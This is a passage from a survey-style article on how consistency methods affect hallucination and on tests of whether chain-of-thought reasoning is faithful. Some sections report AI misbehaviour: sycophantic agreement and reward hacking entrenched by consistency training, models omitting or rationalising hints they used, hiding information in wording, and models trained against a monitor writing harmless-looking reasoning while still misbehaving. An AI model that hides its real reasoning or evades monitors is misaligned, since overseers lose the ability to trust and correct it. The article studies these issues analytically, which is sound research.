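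They prove an upper bound on this spread. The proof assumes that moving passage i from position t to position t + 1 changes the log-odds of the answer by at most Cᵢ/t, so moves matter less further down the prompt. Moving the passage any distance then changes the log-odds by at most Cᵢ × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)). We can turn any order into any other by moving each passage once, and a change in log-odds changes a probability by at most a quarter as much. If C is the sum of the Cᵢ, then

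average spread ≤ (C/4) × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1))

The sum in brackets is about ln n + 0.58. If C is 0.4, the bound is 0.15 for three passages and 0.47 for 60. The bound grows with log n only if C stays the same as passages are added, which requires each passage to matter less in a longer prompt.

Chlon and colleagues tested Qwen2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 3,059 items with 3 to 60 passages each. They used 16 orders per item, dividing the passages into six bands and shuffling only within each band. The spread of the probabilities across orders, measured as their average distance from their mean, grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages, with a slope of 0.377 for Qwen and 0.147 for Llama. The Qwen slope is impossible if the logarithm is natural, as it is elsewhere in the paper, because the spread would have to grow by 1.13 between 3 and 60 passages and it can't exceed 0.5. The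 slopes were much smaller for larger models, at 0.0047 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.0035 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so averaging over orders has much less spread to remove.

Suppose a model gives "supported" a probability of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three orders, for a mean of 0.6. If the evidence supports the claim, the log losses are 0.11, 0.51 and 1.20 nats, or 0.61 on average. The loss of the mean probability is 0.51, so averaging the probabilities lowers the loss by 0.10. If the evidence does not support the claim, the losses are 2.30, 0.92 and 0.36, or 1.19 on average, and the loss of the mean probability is 0.92. Averaging then lowers the loss by 0.28 nats, although the mean still puts more probability on the wrong answer.

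Averaging over the orders never increases the loss, whichever answer is right, because the negative logarithm is convex. But it can raise or lower accuracy. The model in the example favours "supported" in two of the three orders. If "supported" is correct, averaging raises the model's chance of being right from two in three to certainty. If "supported" is wrong, averaging lowers that chance from one in three to zero.

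On the 3,059 items, averaging reduced the loss by 0.104 nats per token for Qwen and 0.010 for Llama. No other fixed weighting of the orders did noticeably better than equal weights. The lower loss does not show that either model became more truthful, because Chlon and colleagues calculated it on whichever answer the model preferred in the original order, whether or not that answer was correct. They write that averaging also improves accuracy but give no accuracy figures for this experiment.

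### Answering or abstaining

The same paper gives a rule for when a model should answer. The rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probabilities of a yes-or-no event,

KL(p ‖ q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If the aim is an error rate of at most 5%, the target probability of a correct answer is 0.95. The required "information budget" is KL(0.95 ‖ q_low), where q_low is the lowest probability of a correct answer in any sampled order. The available budget is the average of KL(p_ref ‖ q) over the orders, where q is the model's probability of a correct answer in each order and p_ref is the probability according to a trusted reference, such as a database. The model answers if the available budget is at least the required one. With an available budget of 2.0 nats, it answers if q_low is 0.10, which requires 1.99 nats, but not if q_low is 0.02, which requires 3.52.

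Chlon and colleagues tested the rule on 528 held-out items, using six orders per item and a version of Gemma 2 9B that they had fine-tuned on similar questions. They set the threshold in advance. They report 95% intervals of 0.0 to 0.7% for the hallucination rate and 20.6 to 27.9% for the abstention rate.

However, the paper counts hallucinations with a yes-or-no criterion separate from correctness on the underlying task, and it notes that the two measures can differ. Of roughly 401 attempted answers, 80.5% were correct and about 78 were wrong. If every wrong answer counts as a hallucination, the rate was close to 20%.

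The rule also used the correct label, because the audit calculated the available budget as the average of −ln q, where q is the model's probability for the correct outcome. A chatbot that already had this label could give the correct answer without the rule.

As printed, the rule can even make the model abstain when the correct answer is likelier and answer when it is less likely. If the correct answer has probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three orders, the required budget is 0.96 nats and the available budget is 0.61, so the model abstains. If the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 in every order, the required budget is 1.99 nats and the available budget is 2.30, so the model answers. An appendix table shows the available budget rising with the average probability of a correct answer, which is the opposite of what the formula gives, so it is unclear which calculation produced the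 audit's results.

The audit also cannot show how much averaging contributed to the low hallucination rate. Chlon and colleagues write that the model achieved this rate "via abstention rather than guessing". Averaging reduced log loss by 0.82 nats in the audit, but they report no hallucination rate for averaging without abstention, or for abstention based on a single order. Using 12 orders instead of 3 raised agreement between the rule's decisions and the yes-or-no criterion only from 94.7% to 97.1%. A tester could separate the effects of averaging and abstention by comparing one order with six while holding the share of answered questions fixed.

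### Changing the evidence instead of the consistency

Chlon and colleagues also ran a randomized experiment that varied how many of the four passages in each prompt supported the answer, from none to three. Going from none to three raised the share of questions answered by 37.5 percentage points and accuracy by 45.6 points, and lowered the hallucination rate by 17.6 points. Prompt length stayed the same, so it could not explain these changes.

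The experiment shows that missing evidence causes errors, but it does not isolate the effect of inconsistency, because prompts with more support also contained more information about the answer. Chlon and colleagues relate the fall in hallucination to their budget measure, at about 12.7 points per nat. The supporting passages could have reduced errors in other ways, for example by containing an answer the model could copy. The available budget also fell by 0.375 nats with each supporting passage, even though the rule is to answer when the budget is large.

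They limit their claims to decisions that someone can check with a rule, a database, a test or a calibrated judge. They exclude unrestricted text without such a check and evidence whose order carries meaning. They also acknowledge that they audited only one fine-tuned model.

The position-numbering experiment by Chlon, Khamis and colleagues comes closer to isolating the effect of order, because they changed neither the evidence nor the model's weights. Qwen2.5-7B's predictions became more consistent, but their log loss did not improve. This is evidence that greater consistency does not help this model, although the researchers did not measure hallucination.

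### Training against logical contradictions

Averaging leaves the model unchanged. Researchers can instead train a model to avoid contradictions by adding a penalty, called a semantic loss, when its probabilities make a logical rule unlikely to hold. Richardson and colleagues define this loss as −ln P(F), where P(F) is the probability that rule F holds. They cite researchers who have trained language models this way, including Calanzone and others (2025), but use the loss themselves only to analyse models. Their results therefore do not show whether training with it makes a model more truthful on facts outside the training set.

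The formula does show how such training can go wrong. Suppose the rule is that Ajax is either north or south of Bex but not both. If a model gives "north" a probability of a and "south" a probability of b, and the loss treats them as independent, then

P(F) = a(1 − b) + b(1 − a)

Model 2 gave 0.8 and 0.4, so P(F) is 0.56 and the loss is 0.58. Model 1 gave 0.1 and 0.9, so P(F) is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20, even though Ajax is north. Training to reduce the loss would move Model 2 towards 1 and 0, which is correct, but would move Model 1 towards 0 and 1, making it certain of a falsehood.

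Like the PROBCT scores, this loss rewards confidence as well as consistency. It is 0.54 for the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, even though they are coherent. Training would again push them towards 1 and 0, making a model overconfident when it was right to be unsure.

Pres and colleagues favour training for consistency, but they advise combining it with an ordinary objective tied to correct answers or helpfulness. Otherwise a model could avoid contradicting itself by giving evasive answers to everything. One of their examples also shows, apparently by accident, how training for consistency can spread an error. A model learns that "Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan", and the training then requires it to reject whatever contradicts this. But Meiji had successors, so the model would also have to deny that Taishō reigned after him.

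### Training answers to agree with the model's own judgements

A language model acts as a generator when it names a noble gas and as a validator when it judges whether argon is one. Its answers in the two roles often disagree. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) describes a way to reduce this disagreement without correctness labels. The method fine-tunes the model only on responses where the two roles agree, on the assumption that these are more likely to be correct, and then repeats the procedure with the new model. But a misconception that affects both roles will pass the filter, and training will reinforce it.

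A generator asked for a noble gas should name helium more often than oganesson, although a validator should accept both, so their raw probabilities can't be compared directly. In *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment*, Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divide the probability of a response by its probability when the prompt asks for a wrong answer. Suppose these probabilities are 0.4 and 0.01 for helium, and 0.002 and 0.00005 for oganesson. Both ratios are 40, so the validator should give both answers odds of about 40 to 1. This method assumes that a word's general frequency affects its probability equally under both prompts. A version that needs less computation divides by the response's probability without any prompt.

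The paper's method, FLORA, trains the generator to rank pairs of responses in the same order as the validator. It also uses correctness labels where they are available, so the fair comparison is with training on labels alone. The table shows results on held-out prompts for three of the paper's six settings. The AUROC is for the generator's corrected scores, and the correlation is between the generator's and validator's scores.

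| Training | Following instructions, Qwen3.5-9B: AUROC, correlation | Coding, Qwen3.5-9B: AUROC, correlation | Naming category members, Gemma 2 9B: AUROC, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69, 0.22 | 0.66, 0.30 | 0.81, 0.48 |
| Labels alone | 0.73, 0.24 | 0.94, 0.56 | 0.88, 0.64 |
| RankAlign | 0.75, 0.33 | 0.90, 0.70 | 0.92, 0.75 |
| FLORA, no-prompt version | 0.80, 0.43 | 0.83, 0.59 | 0.93, 0.74 |
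| FLORA, wrong-answer version | 0.66, 0.45 | 0.89, 0.69 | 0.92, 0.72 |

Naming category members is the only one of the three tasks that tests factual knowledge, and the test categories did not appear in training. On this task, RankAlign, an earlier method that learns from the validator's rankings without FLORA's label-based terms, raised the AUROC from 0.81 to 0.92. Training a generator to agree with its validator can therefore improve how the generator ranks facts. This makes sense when the validator is more accurate than the generator, and Rodriguez and colleagues chose tasks where it was.

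Consistency and correctness did not always rise together. On instruction following, the wrong-answer version of FLORA gave Qwen3.5-9B the highest correlation but the lowest AUROC, below the untrained model's. On coding, training on labels alone gave the highest AUROC but a lower correlation than RankAlign or either version of FLORA. When Rodriguez and colleagues trained Gemma 2 9B with a version of the older label-free fine-tuning, its AUROC on instruction following fell from 0.78 to 0.59, but its correlation also fell almost to zero, so the training had failed to make the model consistent.

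These results do not show that the models hallucinated less. Rodriguez and colleagues scored fixed lists of responses, including many that a model would rarely produce, and acknowledge that they did not show an effect on the model's most probable answers.

### Training for the same answer in every order

Many chatbots search for documents and put them in the prompt before answering. *Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how the order of five retrieved documents affects the answer. Even when the document containing the answer came first, reordering the other four made Llama 3 8B hallucinate on 50.8% of 1,000 sampled questions.

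Their training method runs the model on all 120 orders and groups its internal states to find the different answers it might give. If some are right and some wrong, the model learns to prefer the most common right answer to the most common wrong one. If all are wrong, it learns to prefer the reference answer, or "I don't know" when the documents do not contain that answer. After this training, the 50.8% fell to 28.3%. But reference answers determined what the model was trained to prefer, so the improvement could come from them instead of from consistency.

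Zhang and colleagues therefore compared it with standard preference training, which also used reference answers but took its wrong answers from ordinary sampling. They counted how often the output contained the reference answer on held-out test questions. With one search system, the new method scored 48.1% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, against 44.8% for standard training. It did better in five of six settings and scored 29.5% against 30.4% in the other. This comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of order stability, but the two methods still learned from different wrong answers.

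Other results in the paper suggest that greater stability was not what made the model more accurate. Pos2Distill, a method for reducing the effect of a document's position, lost 0.64 points on the HotpotQA questions when the documents were shuffled, while the new method lost 1.41. Yet Pos2Distill scored only 32.7% in the original order, against 38.9% for the new method. (The change in average score is a rough measure of stability, because individual answers can change without affecting it.)

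### When consistency training makes errors more common

Some consistency training makes a model repeat false statements more often. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied 108 models that they had fine-tuned to have one of four faults. One fault was agreeing with a user's wrong arithmetic, such as when the user suggests that the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 is 8 (it is 6) and asks whether that is right.

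They applied seven kinds of consistency training, and each made this fault worse more often than better. Depending on the method, the fault became less common in 12% to 42% of runs. The effect on other faults was often the opposite. For example, two of the methods reduced reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how a task is scored, in 80% of runs.

Several of these methods sample a few answers, keep the one with the highest score, and train the model on it. Africa and Mani prove that this selection increases errors if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model answers wrongly 60% of the time and always scores its wrong answers above its right ones. The highest-scoring of three samples is then wrong unless all three are right, so it is wrong with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If right answers always scored higher, it would be wrong only when all three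 were wrong, with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. Training on the selected answers can therefore make an occasional error so consistent that repeated sampling would no longer reveal it.

But selection explained only part of what they observed. Fine-tuning a model on its own unselected outputs accounted for much of the reduction in the less stable faults. An experiment on hallucination therefore needs a comparison model trained on its own unselected answers. Otherwise, researchers could mistake the effect of retraining for a benefit of consistency.

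## Testing whether stated reasoning is faithful

Testers can look up a birthday or add up two probabilities, but they have no record of what produced a model's answer. Researchers therefore test faithfulness indirectly, by changing the question, the written reasoning or the model's internal state and observing the effect. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets several conditions for a faithful chain of thought, including that it disclose every critical cause of the answer and that the answer depend on the written steps. A chain can meet either condition without the other, and most tests check only one.

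### Adding a cue to the question

Suppose a model normally answers that Ajax is north of Bex. When a tester adds "A professor thinks Ajax is south of Bex" to the question, the model answers "south" and gives geographical reasons. If its reasoning doesn't mention the professor, the tester counts it as unfaithful because it leaves out what changed the answer.

Turpin and others used this kind of test in 2023. In one version they reordered the multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked the option in that position, that accuracy fell by up to 36%, and that the models' explanations never mentioned the pattern.

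Chen and others (2025) added a hint containing an answer to reasoning models' prompts and checked whether the models acknowledged using it. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) cites the same study for a rate below 20%, probably because it counts different hints or models. In another study cited by Barez and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3, which lacks the reasoning training, mentioned them only 7% of the time.

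Zaman and Srivastava (2025) set out the procedure formally in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*. They record a model's normal answer, then choose one of the other options at random and add a hint in its favour. They keep only the cases where the model switches to the hinted option, and use a second model to check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The hint was a professor's opinion, a line of metadata or a pattern of black squares marking the answer. For three small models and three sets of questions, at least 80% of the chains did not mention the hint, whichever kind was used, and nearly all left it out when it was the metadata or the squares. The second model's labels matched the researchers' own only 80% of the time, so the exact rates are uncertain.

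How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on whether the hint is right. Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged a strong harmful hint in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful hints. A model's rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which hints the testers used.

A model can also leave out a hint for innocent reasons. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, a post on the Alignment Forum, points out that models write down intermediate results they will need later, such as 419,430 when converting the hexadecimal number 66666 to decimal. A hint is already in the prompt, so the model has little need to write it down. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) adds that a model may not recognise the hint, in which case we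 should not expect the model to mention it.

Zaman and Srivastava argue that many chains that omit a hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful. They drew 128 samples per question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B, when the hint was a professor's opinion, this chance was close to 0.9 with 16 samples. But if each sample mentions the hint with probability p, the chance is 1 − (1 − p)¹⁶, which reaches 0.9 when p is about 0.13. A user who reads a single chain would then find no mention of the hint 87% of the time. For the metadata and squares hints, drawing more samples raised the chance of a mention very little, which fits unfaithfulness better than incompleteness.

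In another test of the failed chains, Zaman and Srivastava replaced the whole chain with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. They conclude that these chains did contribute to the answer. This is compatible with the cue test's result, because a hint can bias the reasoning, which can then determine the answer. In that case, the model would have used its three sentences of geography, but the reader would not know why it chose sentences that favour "south".

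### Cutting short, corrupting or replacing the reasoning

Lanham and colleagues tested whether a model's answers depend on its written reasoning. They cut off each chain of thought after each sentence in turn and asked the model to answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer with none of the reasoning as with all of it, the reasoning may be post-hoc. On two sets of school science questions and the similar OpenBookQA, the chain changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On AQuA, a set of algebra problems, it changed the answer more than 60% of the time.

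Another test inserted mistakes into the model's stated reasoning. In the television problem, a helper model changed the share of owners with at least four televisions from 24% to 20%. The tested model then calculated 20% of 30% as 6%, and picked 4.67% because 6% was not an option. The correct answer, 7.2%, was slightly closer to 6%, so the model was not just returning to the answer it would have given without the mistake.

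Reasoning can change a model's answers without making them much more accurate. On LogiQA, a set of logic questions, a chain of thought raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%, yet AQuA was the only task where answers depended more on the chain. The chains must have replaced right answers with wrong ones almost as often as they corrected wrong ones.

Lanham and colleagues ran two more tests, both for hidden computation. A model might use the extra tokens for work that it doesn't write down, so they replaced the chain with a row of dots, which did not improve accuracy. A model might also hide information in its choice of words, but paraphrasing the chain left performance about the same. Barez and colleagues cite later experiments in which filler tokens did help, especially after training designed for the purpose, so the result with dots does not hold for every model.

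If editing a model's written reasoning leaves its answer unchanged, that does not prove the reasoning was unfaithful. A model may be able to calculate √144 and also recall that it is 12, so deleting the written step "144 = 12 × 12" need not change its answer, even if the step accurately described one of those two routes. A changed answer is ambiguous too, because editing creates text that the model would be unlikely to write, and its strangeness can affect the answer.

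Lanham and colleagues asked for the final answer in a new turn, which lets the model solve the problem again from the question. Jia and Mu tried to prevent this. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, altered one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue from there. If the model then reached a wrong answer, they counted the error as having propagated. The table gives each model's accuracy on the original questions, followed by the percentage of altered chains in which the error propagated.

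| Model | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Exam questions (MMLU) | Hard reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 86.5, 3.9 | 74.8, 22.3 | 57.9, 40.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3, 12.4 | 40.8, 62.8 | 40.1, 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 38.5, 5.1 | 52.4, 2.7 | 20.2, 16.8 |

For Gemma and Llama, errors propagated more often on the sets where the model was less accurate. Jia and Mu conclude that a model's answer depends more on its written reasoning as tasks become harder for the model. But accuracy alone does not determine the rate. Llama on GSM8K and Gemma on BIG-Bench Hard had similar accuracies (55.3% and 57.9%), but errors propagated in 12.4% and 40.9% of cases, respectively. The DeepSeek model, which was trained for reasoning, followed the altered steps much less often and did not show the same pattern.

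The comparison between sets has another weakness, because the researchers altered numbers in GSM8K but inserted false claims in words elsewhere. They therefore ran the missing combinations on Gemma. False claims propagated in 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, and altered numbers propagated in 64.5% of cases on a hard arithmetic task. They attribute 98.8% of the explained variation to difficulty and 0.8% to the kind of alteration, based on a regression on all the data. This understates the effect of the kind of alteration, at least for arithmetic. On the hard task, false claims propagated in only 18.6% of cases, 46 points fewer than altered numbers. The altered-number cases on that task made up only 939 of the 28,584 in the regression, so they had little weight in the overall figure.

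Scoring errors also accounted for some of the wrong answers. When two people checked a random sample, they found propagation in 24% of the BIG-Bench Hard cases, compared with 44% under the automatic labels. This is still more than the 15% they found for MMLU and the 0% for GSM8K, so the trend remains but is weaker. The best evidence for the trend comes from within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of alteration were the same and the rate ranged from 7.5% for high-school psychology to 53.7% for global facts.

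Jia and Mu acknowledge that their test measures only whether the written steps constrain the answer. A model that ignores an altered step in an easy sum may still have described its original calculation accurately. They also tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

### Labelling individual chains

These tests mostly give a rate for a model or a task, but a user wants to know whether to believe one chain of thought. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than 1,000 chains from four models, on questions about logic, general knowledge, algebra and biology. The experts classed 41.66% of the unfaithful chains as post-hoc reasoning and 57.71% as spurious, meaning that the steps look coherent but have no real causal connection to the question or the answer. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step.

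| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 605 | 185 |
| Wrong answer | 189 | 204 |

By these counts, the experts judged the reasoning unfaithful for 23% of correct answers and 52% of wrong ones. Unfaithful reasoning and wrong answers therefore tend to occur together, but neither guarantees the other. Correct answers with faithful reasoning were only 51% of the total. (The paper says that the other three groups together make up nearly 40%, but its own counts give 49%.)

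Shen and colleagues say that the models' actual reasoning path is unobservable and that the experts' labels rest on signs in the text. The experts agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.97. This shows that they applied the same criteria, but it doesn't show that the criteria identify what caused the answers. A chain that skips a step may still include everything the model did. A model that took its answer from a hint may also write a smooth rationalisation that contains none of the signs. Labelling could also account for part of the link between wrong answers and unfaithful reasoning, if experts find gaps more easily when they can see that the answer is wrong.

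The experts judged 18% of chains unfaithful on the easy logic questions and 38% on the hard ones, whereas Jia and Mu found that answers depend more on the written steps in harder tasks. These results can both be true, because a model may rely heavily on its written steps for a hard problem and still skip some of them or contradict itself, which the experts count as unfaithfulness.

### Comparing the reasoning with internal computation

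A more direct approach is to look inside the model for the causes of its answer. Lindsey and others (2025), in Anthropic work described by Barez and colleagues, gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but tracing its internal computation showed that it had worked backwards from the hint. It divided 4 by 5 to get an intermediate value that would lead to 4, then wrote that the cosine was 0.8. This is post-hoc reasoning in the strict sense, and the evidence for it does not depend on whether the model mentioned the hint.

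In a second case, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for sums of nearby numbers. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digit by digit and carrying. The explanation left out a method the model used, but nothing suggests that a hint determined the answer.

To obtain such evidence, researchers use circuit tracing. They replace parts of the model with a stand-in that breaks its activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. The contribution of feature s to a later feature or output t is then

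contribution = (activation of s) × (linear influence of s on t)

The resulting graph shows what led to the next token in the stand-in, which only approximates the model. Jia and Mu note that the method takes a lot of work and has been limited to individual examples.

Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal states, take less compute. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) used them to predict, before a model had written any reasoning, whether it would rationalise a hinted answer. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, report that models trained to follow instructions often settle on an answer before they begin to reason in writing. A successful probe alone would not establish this, just as we can predict that a competent student will answer 95 to 36 + 59 even though the student may still have to do the sum. Cox and colleagues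 also steered the models' internal activations, which can test whether the early state influences the answer.

Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to make circuit tracing practical for detecting individual unfaithful chains. Their method, CIE-Scorer, works in four steps:

- In each sentence of the reasoning, it selects a few tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement would change what follows.
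- It traces the circuit that leads to those tokens and compresses it into a list of numbers.
- It represents the sentence itself by the average of the model's hidden states across its tokens.
- It builds one graph of the whole chain from the circuits and another from the sentences, and measures the distance between them.

The researchers train the system on the FaithCoT-Bench labels so that the distance is small for chains labelled faithful and large for those labelled unfaithful. The table compares its F1 score, in percent, with those of other detectors on chains from Llama 3.1 8B. F1 is high only if a detector finds most of the unfaithful chains and raises few false alarms.

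| Detector | Logic | General knowledge | Algebra | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.4 | 42.7 | 37.4 | 43.8 |
| Cutting the chain short | 48.6 | 52.6 | 53.3 | 48.3 |
| Adding mistakes | 47.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 | 51.6 |
| Faithful-Judge, a language model that reads the chain | 77.7 | 69.7 | 67.8 | 79.2 |
| CIE-Scorer | 60.8 | 71.5 | 72.8 | 79.7 |

The 2026 paper describes CIE-Scorer as the best method on all four sets, but its comparison leaves out Faithful-Judge. CIE-Scorer scores 0.5 to 5 points higher than the Faithful-Judge results in the original benchmark paper on three sets, and 17 points lower on logic. The two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same chains, because CIE-Scorer needs some of the labelled chains for training.

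More importantly, all these scores measure agreement with labels from experts who read the text. Faithful-Judge reads the same text, which gives it an advantage over tests that intervene on the reasoning. CIE-Scorer uses internal evidence, but it is trained to reproduce the same labels. A detector that caught a rationalisation the experts missed would be marked wrong. The results show that internal states help to predict expert judgements, but not that CIE-Scorer detects stated reasoning that differs from the model's actual computation.

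### Do the tests measure only agreement among outputs?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that the usual tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tester gives a model specially designed inputs and checks whether its outputs fit together. Self-consistency here means agreement between a model's answers and its explanations, not between repeated samples or between probabilities. Such agreement is necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because one part of a model could produce the answer and another could produce an explanation that fits it, without either influencing the other.

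They ran the existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2 passed the cue and paraphrasing tests on every example, because those tests require the answer to stay the same and GPT-2's answers hardly changed under any of the edits. For the same reason, it failed every example when the researchers cut its chain of thought short, replaced it with filler or added mistakes, since passing those tests requires the answer to change.

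Disagreement between the tests does not prove the objection, because tests for different faults should give different results. Lanham and colleagues designed each of their tests to rule out one kind of unfaithfulness and considered none of them conclusive. A failed test can also be informative even when nothing is known about the model's internals. For example, if replacing the whole chain of thought with dots never changes the answer, the answer does not depend on that text. The objection is much stronger when a model passes, because an unfaithful model could pass in many ways.

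It also affects how we can test Luo and colleagues' suspicion. As with hallucination, contradictions between a model's outputs can directly lower its faithfulness score, so the test itself can create part of the correlation between inconsistency and unfaithfulness. This risk is greatest in tests that use both a question and its reverse.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares the parts of the input that affect the answer with those that affect the explanation. It starts from the Shapley value φⱼ of each input token j, which is the token's average effect on the output's probability when it is present rather than masked, taken over combinations of the other tokens. The method converts these values into shares,

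rⱼ = φⱼ / (|φ₁| + |φ₂| + … + |φₙ|)

The method computes each input token's share once for the answer and once for every token of the explanation. It then averages the sizes of each input token's shares across the explanation, and takes the cosine similarity between the resulting list and the answer's list. Suppose an input has three tokens whose shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the answer and 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 for the explanation. The similarity is 0.21/0.46, or about 0.46. If the two lists were the same, it would be 1.

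CC-SHAP gives a graded score, shows which tokens are responsible for it, and doesn't require anyone to judge what the explanation mentions. But the objection still applies to it. Parcalabescu and Frank say that it measures self-consistency, and they present it as a small step towards measuring faithfulness. It infers each token's role from how the output changes when parts of the input are masked, and two very different computations can depend on the same tokens. In the main results, the highest average score for a chain of thought was 0.35, for GPT-2 on a common-sense task where the model was right 49% of the time and guessing would give 50%.

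The measure can also miss the fault that the cue test was designed to find. If the professor's opinion leads a model to answer "south" and to give geographical reasons for that answer, the word "professor" may have a large share in both lists. CC-SHAP would then be high even though the explanation never mentions the professor.

Circuit tracing answers the objection better because it examines how the model computed the answer. In the trigonometry case, Lindsey and others traced the hint's influence on the invented cosine. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that even with this kind of evidence, someone has to decide how much the computations behind an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation counts as unfaithful.

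### Frontier models in late 2026

All the failure rates above come from models released in 2025 or earlier, many of them small. It is unclear whether newer models are more faithful. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models gave less faithful reasoning on most tasks, but Barez and colleagues describe the evidence on size as mixed. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained for reasoning, mentioned hints far more often than DeepSeek-V3.

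Some researchers care less about complete faithfulness than about monitorability, which is how well an observer can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. Incomplete reasoning can still reveal a harmful plan, and a model may have to write out a plan that is too complicated to carry out otherwise. But training can make misbehaviour harder to detect this way. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers rewarded models for reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. The models learned to write such reasoning but continued to misbehave. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model.

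Outside researchers have also lost some access to models' reasoning, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now show users only a summary of it for their newest models. When a summary does not mention a hint, a tester cannot tell whether the original reasoning mentioned it. The truncation and corruption tests require the original text, because the tester has to cut or alter the steps that the model will read.

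## Testing whether inconsistency explains unfaithful reasoning

Many models can answer a question either directly or after a chain of thought, so they give two probabilities for the same answer. A short calculation shows that these probabilities need not differ most where the reasoning is unfaithful, although we would expect them to if inconsistency caused unfaithful reasoning.

### Averaging over chains of thought

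Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, split the probability that a model writes reasoning R and then gives answer A to question Q into two stages:

P(A, R | Q) = P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

Adding this up over all the chains of thought that the model might write gives the law of total probability:

P(A | Q) = Σ P(R | Q) × P(A | Q, R)

The probability of an answer is therefore its average over the chains, weighted by how often the model writes each one.

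In case A, a model answers a yes-or-no question after writing one of two chains of reasoning. It writes the first with probability 0.7 and then answers "yes" with probability 0.9. It writes the second with probability 0.3 and then answers "yes" with probability 0.2. The average probability of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Without written reasoning, the same model gives "yes" a probability of 0.40, which is 0.29 lower. Despite this gap, the answer depends on the written reasoning, because replacing the first chain with the second lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.9 to 0.2.

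In case B, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.69 after either chain, and also 0.69 without any reasoning. There is no gap, but the reasoning doesn't affect the answer, even if the first chain argues for "yes" and the second for "no". A consistency test would pass this model and flag the one in case A.

Two more cases complete the set.

| Case | "Yes" after first chain | "Yes" after second chain | Average | Direct answer | Gap | Effect of swapping the chains |
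|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.70 |
| D | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0 |

Case D could occur if the instruction to reason changed the model's answer but the content of the reasoning did not. All four combinations are possible because the gap depends only on the average answer across chains, while the effect of the reasoning depends on how the answer varies between them. Consistency therefore does not show whether the reasoning is faithful, since faithfulness concerns what the answer depends on.

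As with the separate questions about Ajax and Bex, the gap in case A doesn't break any of the probability rules for strings, because the direct prompt and the reasoning prompt are different texts. The two numbers conflict only if we read both as the model's degree of belief in the same statement.

A gap between the probabilities a model gives to answers before and after reasoning can be a good sign. Someone who guesses at 17 × 24 and then works it out should end up giving the possible answers different probabilities. In tests by Wan and colleagues, OLMo2-7B solved 24% of the AQuA algebra problems directly and 53% with a chain of thought. The model could not improve this much without changing the probabilities of many answers. Training it to repeat its direct answers after reasoning would remove both the gap and the improvement.

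### When a gap counts as faithfulness

One measure of faithfulness counts a chain of thought as faithful if its answer differs from the model's direct answer. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) used this measure to study whether sampling more chains makes reasoning more faithful. Four models answered 100 GSM8K problems with 1, 5 or 20 chains per problem, and a majority vote chose the final answer.

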